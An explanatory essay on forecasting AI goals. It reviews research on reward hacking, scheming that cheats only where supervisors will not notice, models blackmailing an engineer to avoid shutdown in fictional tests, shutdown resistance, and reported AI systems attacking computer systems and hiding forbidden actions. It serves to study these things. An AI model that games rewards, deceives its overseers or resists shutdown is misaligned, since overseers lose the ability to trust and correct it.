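A forecast of an AI's goals can be based on a process that makes some goals more likely than others, rather than on a count of the goals it might have. Flawed rewards might teach a system the wrong goal, a general preference for simple ideas might turn its goals into something alien, or competition might eliminate agents whose goals put them at a disadvantage. Orthogonality is compatible with these processes but doesn't imply that any of them will occur.

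### How reward could teach the wrong goal

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, tie the worry about power-seeking AI to how developers train real systems. They assume that a developer trains a large network to predict text, then trains it further on many kinds of computer work with rewards that reflect human judgements (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and that the resulting system is far more capable than the models of the time.

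The argument begins with errors in the rewards. In one early experiment, people rewarded a program when its simulated claw seemed to grasp a ball. The program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Ngo and colleagues expect such errors to become harder to spot as systems produce longer and more complex work. For example, a system rewarded for new scientific findings might get the most reward by faking its data.

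A system with situational awareness can exploit these errors more selectively. If it knows what its supervisors check, it can cheat only where it expects nobody to notice, and training that punishes the cheating people catch then favours this undetected kind. Ngo and colleagues report that a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training.

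All this concerns behaviour during training. To predict behaviour afterwards, Ngo and colleagues need a premise about goals. They count a system as having a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether those actions will lead to certain outcomes. They say future networks will work this way much more than existing ones, because planning is useful, but don't say how far existing ones already do. They also expect the goals to be broad, applying to longer periods and larger tasks than any in training. One of their examples is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.

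InstructGPT is fair evidence that trained goals can broaden, but the goal that broadened was obedience, which its developers wanted. Breadth makes good goals more reliable as well as making bad ones more dangerous, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect bad goals.

Ngo and colleagues rely on a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They describe three ways a bad goal could correlate with reward. Human raters may make the same mistake across many tasks, so that convincing them brings more reward than telling the truth. A system may come to aim at the feedback itself, such as the number a supervisor records. The kinds of tasks people set may also link a goal to reward. Many tasks require gathering resources, for instance, so training might reinforce gathering resources for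 its own sake.

Suppose raters judge 95 answers in every 100 correctly and reward a convincing falsehood in the other five. A system that aims to tell the truth earns 95 rewards, while one that aims to convince the raters earns 100. Training therefore favours convincing the raters, but only because of the five cases where the two goals call for different answers. If the system never tries a falsehood in those cases, training has no falsehood to reward.

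The rule of thumb gives good grounds for expecting goals that are somewhat wrong. Ngo and colleagues then use instrumental convergence, stated as a claim about what is useful, to conclude that systems with broad, misaligned goals will tend to seek power. They add that such a system might behave well in training for the reasons Carlsmith gives in his account of scheming, so training would keep reinforcing its goals. They speculate that after release such systems could gain enough power to threaten humanity.

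Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that a system could learn good goals alongside bad ones and that the good ones might restrain it. But they worry that a system that searches hard enough will find harmful plans that its good goals fail to rule out. For example, a system might want to be honest and also to make as much money as possible, but wrongly classify one dishonest plan in 1,000 as honest. If it considers 10,000 dishonest plans, it will classify about ten as honest, and it will adopt one of them if that plan makes more money than any honest plan. The risk depends on how hard the system searches, how much it values money and how often its idea of honesty differs from ours. They don't estimate any of these, and their conclusion that misaligned goals are likely is much better supported than the step to a catastrophic bid for power.

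### Motivations that score equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops the same idea. It examines which motivations would lead a system to act in ways that make training keep those motivations. Its example is a coding agent whose reward depends on a score from another model and on how many tests its code passes, including some that contain mistakes.

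| What the system cares about | How it scores in training | What it would probably do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward itself, or keeping its influence | As high as possible | Continue to follow whatever earns reward or influence |
| A long-term goal, such as paperclips | As high as possible, because good scores lead to release and release leads to paperclips | Try to gain lasting power |
| A patchwork of habits, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader | As high as possible, if the habits cover all the training tasks | Anything from behaving much as it did in training to seeking power, depending on the habits |
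| What its developers intended | Lower, because correct code fails the mistaken tests | What its developers intended |

The intended motivation is at a disadvantage whenever the rewards are wrong. The other three motivations score equally well, so we can't predict from training scores alone which of them a system will have.

The tie matters because, as the follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, systems that behave identically in training can behave very differently once they have more opportunities. Similarly, an interest in status or a taste for risk may have had modest effects in a small band of hunter-gatherers, but today it can lead someone to collect followers on social media or start a company.

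Other influences on learning might break the tie. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. A patchwork of habits might require even less reasoning. The counting argument for scheming instead favours long-term goals, because there are far more of them than ways of wanting reward. None of these considerations has a measured weight.

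The author also doesn't expect training to find only the highest-scoring motivations. Current models often don't cheat in ways that would raise their score, because they never tried them in training, and much of their behaviour still comes from the text they first learned to predict. Developers can also test a system before release, for example by offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that cares only about reward will accept the offer and reveal its motivation.

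In the follow-up, the author admits that the model leaves out what may turn out to be the main influence, an AI's own reflection on its goals. It also leaves out anything like culture, which accounts for much of what people want, and the author expects AI motivations to change in similar ways after release. The post is therefore more useful for listing possible motivations than for forecasting which will prevail. It supports the expectation that flawed rewards produce some unintended motivation, but a long-term goal that calls for seizing power is only one of the possibilities.

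### The pressure towards simple goals

In 2024 Ngo described a process that would favour much stranger goals. He presented it as his own version of an argument by Yudkowsky and didn't say that he endorsed it. According to the argument, increasingly intelligent AI systems will come to want as many as possible of something like "squiggles", which are tiny patterns that mean nothing to people.

Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence is largely skill at finding patterns, which lets a mind store many facts in a short form. As a system becomes more intelligent, it should describe the world more compactly, and because it has to store its goals too, they should also become simpler. He suggests that the simplest goals add up the value of many separate pieces and apply everywhere. For example, making as many squiggles as possible anywhere light could carry them is a simpler goal than making as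 many as possible in this room, because physics alone can define the limits of the first, while the second needs a definition of a room that covers awkward cases.

Rewards may not protect a complicated goal from the pressure towards simplicity, because a system that understands its situation may behave well in training whatever its goals are. Ngo compares this simplification with the reasoning of utilitarian philosophers who begin with ordinary values, such as honesty and dignity, and conclude that only pleasure matters. Some of them would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure.

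One reader objected that animals' goals seem to become more complex with intelligence rather than simpler. Dogs have more complex goals than paramecia, and people have more complex goals than dogs. A great mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A more intelligent mind may describe any one thing more briefly, but it has many more things to describe, so its goals as a whole can become more complex.

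Another objection was that a shorter description needn't mean a different goal. Suppose a simple system wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers up to ten. If it learns what even numbers are, it can describe its goal more briefly, but it will still pick the same numbers. Ngo answered that old goals often don't fit new concepts. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat and wants to reach its edge needs a new goal after learning that it is round. They might decide to visit the poles or go into space. Ngo expects people and machines to prefer replacements that are simple in terms of their new concepts.

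Ngo's answer is a good argument that learning can change goals, but it doesn't show that the new goals will be alien, since a trip into space is a familiar human goal and making squiggles is not. Which goals are simple also depends on the concepts a system already has. A model that has read many descriptions of helpful people may need very little extra storage for the goal of being helpful. In Ngo's earlier paper with Chan and Mindermann, simplicity favoured "follow instructions" over "follow instructions in English", which is a broader version of what the developers wanted.

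Ngo weakened the argument in a sequel, arguing that minds need quick access to facts as well as short descriptions. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution does not forget the individual animals, even though the theory would help reconstruct some of the facts about them. Ngo therefore replaced compression with the claim that intelligence makes ideas more systematic, so that a few general ones organise the rest.

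He also saw two obstacles to goals becoming as simple as possible. Developers can use other tools, including methods for inspecting a network's internal workings, to keep goals from drifting. The system itself also has a reason to resist changes to its current goals, even if resisting makes it less intelligent. Keeping one's goals is on Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals, usually as a reason to worry, but here it would protect good goals as well as bad ones.

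When Ngo asked a defender of the squiggle idea for a number, the defender guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. The defender thought this could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Two orders of magnitude on odds of 1 to 3 gives a range from about 0.3% to 97%. The defender also said that the squiggles didn't need to be small, as long as the result was worthless. The guess is a claim about likelihood, but the range is so wide that the estimate is almost completely uncertain.

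### Competition and the cost of arbitrary goals

Other writers argue that arbitrary goals are at a disadvantage. One version is that orthogonality is inefficient. A planner that keeps its goal separate from its knowledge can accept any goal, as a satellite navigation system can accept any address, but it has to search for a new plan each time. A system trained for one kind of task can turn its solutions into habits, which is faster and requires it to learn only what that task needs. On this argument, developers will mostly build systems whose goals and abilities are hard to separate, because full separation is too inefficient.

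The argument gives an economic reason for something Garfinkel had noticed about thermostats and chess computers. It counts against stories in which a machine becomes vastly more intelligent while some silly early goal stays unchanged. But a system whose goals and abilities are inseparable can still be dangerous. For example, an industrial controller might become extremely good at running a factory and poison a nearby town.

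Language models have also made some goals easy to change. Since 2023, programs such as AutoGPT have let users type in a goal for a language model to plan towards. The same abilities can thus serve many assigned goals, although the model keeps habits from its training, such as refusing certain requests.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence and having more options for their own sake will tend to beat those that value something else. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind.

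The author thinks a paperclip maker has disadvantages that its rivals avoid. As it learns more physics, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also reject improvements that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. The author adds that human motives expanded as people gained knowledge. For example, an urge to explore the next valley became a wish to map the radiation left over from the early universe. The author concludes that we shouldn't expect a far more intelligent mind to keep a narrow goal unchanged.

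Whether these costs matter depends on their size, which the post doesn't estimate. Suppose two rivals each increase their resources by 10% a year, but one also loses 1% every year to its preoccupation with paperclips. After 100 years it has about 37% as much as its rival, and after 500 years less than 1%. If it loses only a millionth each year, the two are still almost equal after 500 years. A patient paperclip maker could keep the loss small by making no paperclips until the competition was over.

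One reader replied that nobody holds the view the post attacks. The reader said that even the strong form of orthogonality is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch. It doesn't mean that competition is equally likely to produce any goal, an idea the reader called trivially false. People who worry about AI had also long discussed how goals might change as a mind acquires new concepts.

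This is right about the thesis, but "nobody" is too strong. The defender who gave squiggles one-in-four odds took seriously the prospect of a superintelligence with the kind of goal the post's author finds implausible. The reader does show that people who expect such a superintelligence need an argument other than orthogonality.

The author considers lock-in the strongest objection. An agent with a dull goal, such as making paperclips, might gain control of everything once and face no competitors afterwards. The author answers that it would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for surprises. That is true, but the agent could value intelligence only as a means of protecting its paperclips, and no rival would exist to outcompete it for that.

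If the post is right that competition favours agents that want ever greater abilities for their own sake, the future is more dangerous in one respect. Bostrom had to argue that agents would pursue power because it is useful, and that argument would no longer be needed. The author grants that such agents might not care whether people survive. For now, however, developers and customers do much of the selecting, by discarding systems that misbehave and paying for ones that work. This favours goals that look good to people, so it has the same weakness as human feedback.

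The post lists observations that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models preserving the literal targets of their training while their understanding of the world changes greatly. Existing experiments address the simpler question of how far anything instilled by training carries over to situations the training didn't cover.

### What trained models carry over

The best-known early examples of goal misgeneralisation, including the CoinRun experiment, come from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. In another of the paper's games, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent collected many more keys than it could use.

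Ngo and colleagues distinguish having the wrong goal from incompetence because better abilities correct only incompetence. Better planning would help an agent that stumbles in a new maze, but it would make an agent with the wrong goal more efficient at gathering useless keys.

These were small agents in simple games. Newer experiments use language models trained on text about nearly everything. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown.

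The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour and concluded that this was not the main cause. Most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model took no actions. They think that when the model faced a situation this training hadn't covered, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in its training text might. The model misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. So the problem seems to have come mainly from a gap in training rather than from the flawed rewards that Ngo and colleagues stress.

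Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

| Extra training | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of the AI resisting temptation in very similar stories | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
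| More examples of that kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's principles | Not stated | 19% |

Training on a small set of examples in which the model gave someone else thoughtful advice changed its behaviour a lot. Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations nearly the same as the tests had little effect. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included stories resembling the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods.

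In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Few of these texts described situations like those in the tests, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted when the researchers trained similar models further with rewards.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training can change what a model learns from later training. They trained models on documents discussing a description of intended behaviour, which differed between models, and then trained them all on identical examples. The models could end up with different values. This is direct evidence that examples of behaviour don't settle a model's values, and it suggests that developers can influence which of the values that fit the examples a model adopts.

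Both results fit Amodei's picture of training as a selection among characters that a model has learned from human writing. Anthropic's *persona selection model* develops this account and holds that the selected character's traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. If so, telling the model about the character's principles would affect its behaviour in more situations than showing it a single example of what the character did. Anthropic is less sure whether later training also gives models goals of their own, separate from any character, and whether the account will hold as that training becomes longer and more intensive.

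The successes are not typical of the whole field. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update explains why Anthropic's researchers are putting more effort into finding out what models are thinking. It reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. It adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, which makes it harder to check why the model behaves well.

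Lindsey's verdict and Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible, since the obvious method in *Teaching Claude Why* also failed to carry over well. The experiments show that some training affects behaviour far beyond its examples, but so far researchers have learned which kinds of training do this mainly by trying them. Kutasov and colleagues call several of their findings surprising. They also warn that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat for reward, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

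### Mildly wrong goals and catastrophic ones

Researchers have found that some leading models resist shutdown in some tests. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) expects little dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones will unless people intervene. The case for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that systems will resist shutdown when, if left running, they would destroy humanity's future. Thorstad argues that the existing evidence gives little support to this claim, because the tests involved no serious harm and clearer instructions could remove much of the resistance.

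He also argues that a system that wants to finish some calculations and also cares about people might ignore a request to stop when only the calculations are at stake, but obey when continuing would kill everyone. A catastrophe would ruin many of the things an agent with several goals might care about, so such an agent has more reasons to accept shutdown as the stakes rise. This is a good objection to treating small acts of resistance as early stages of large ones, but it assumes that the system gives people's welfare real weight and recognises the danger it is causing, and a system whose training went wrong may do neither.

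The case that AI systems will have mildly wrong goals is much stronger. Rewards contain errors, and models have behaved badly in situations that their training didn't cover. It would be surprising if a highly capable system made by similar methods had exactly the goals its developers intended. But developers can greatly reduce particular faults, and few of the faults seen so far involve a stable goal that a model pursues across situations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

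A catastrophic goal would have to be wrong about something as important as whether people keep control of their future, last across many situations, survive developers' attempts to find it, and belong to a system that could act on it. Experiments on current models provide evidence about the first three conditions but can't reproduce the fourth, so the claim about AI pursuing catastrophic goals remains largely untested.

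Low failure rates in tests are limited evidence too. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate on tests of that kind could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The rate could be higher in situations unlike the tests.

An average failure rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A rate of 1% could mean that a model has one chance in 100 of misbehaving in any situation, or that it always misbehaves in one kind of situation out of 100. If 10,000 copies worked separately and failed at random, about 100 would misbehave at a given moment, and the others might help stop them. If all the copies met the kind of situation in which the model always fails, they would all misbehave together.
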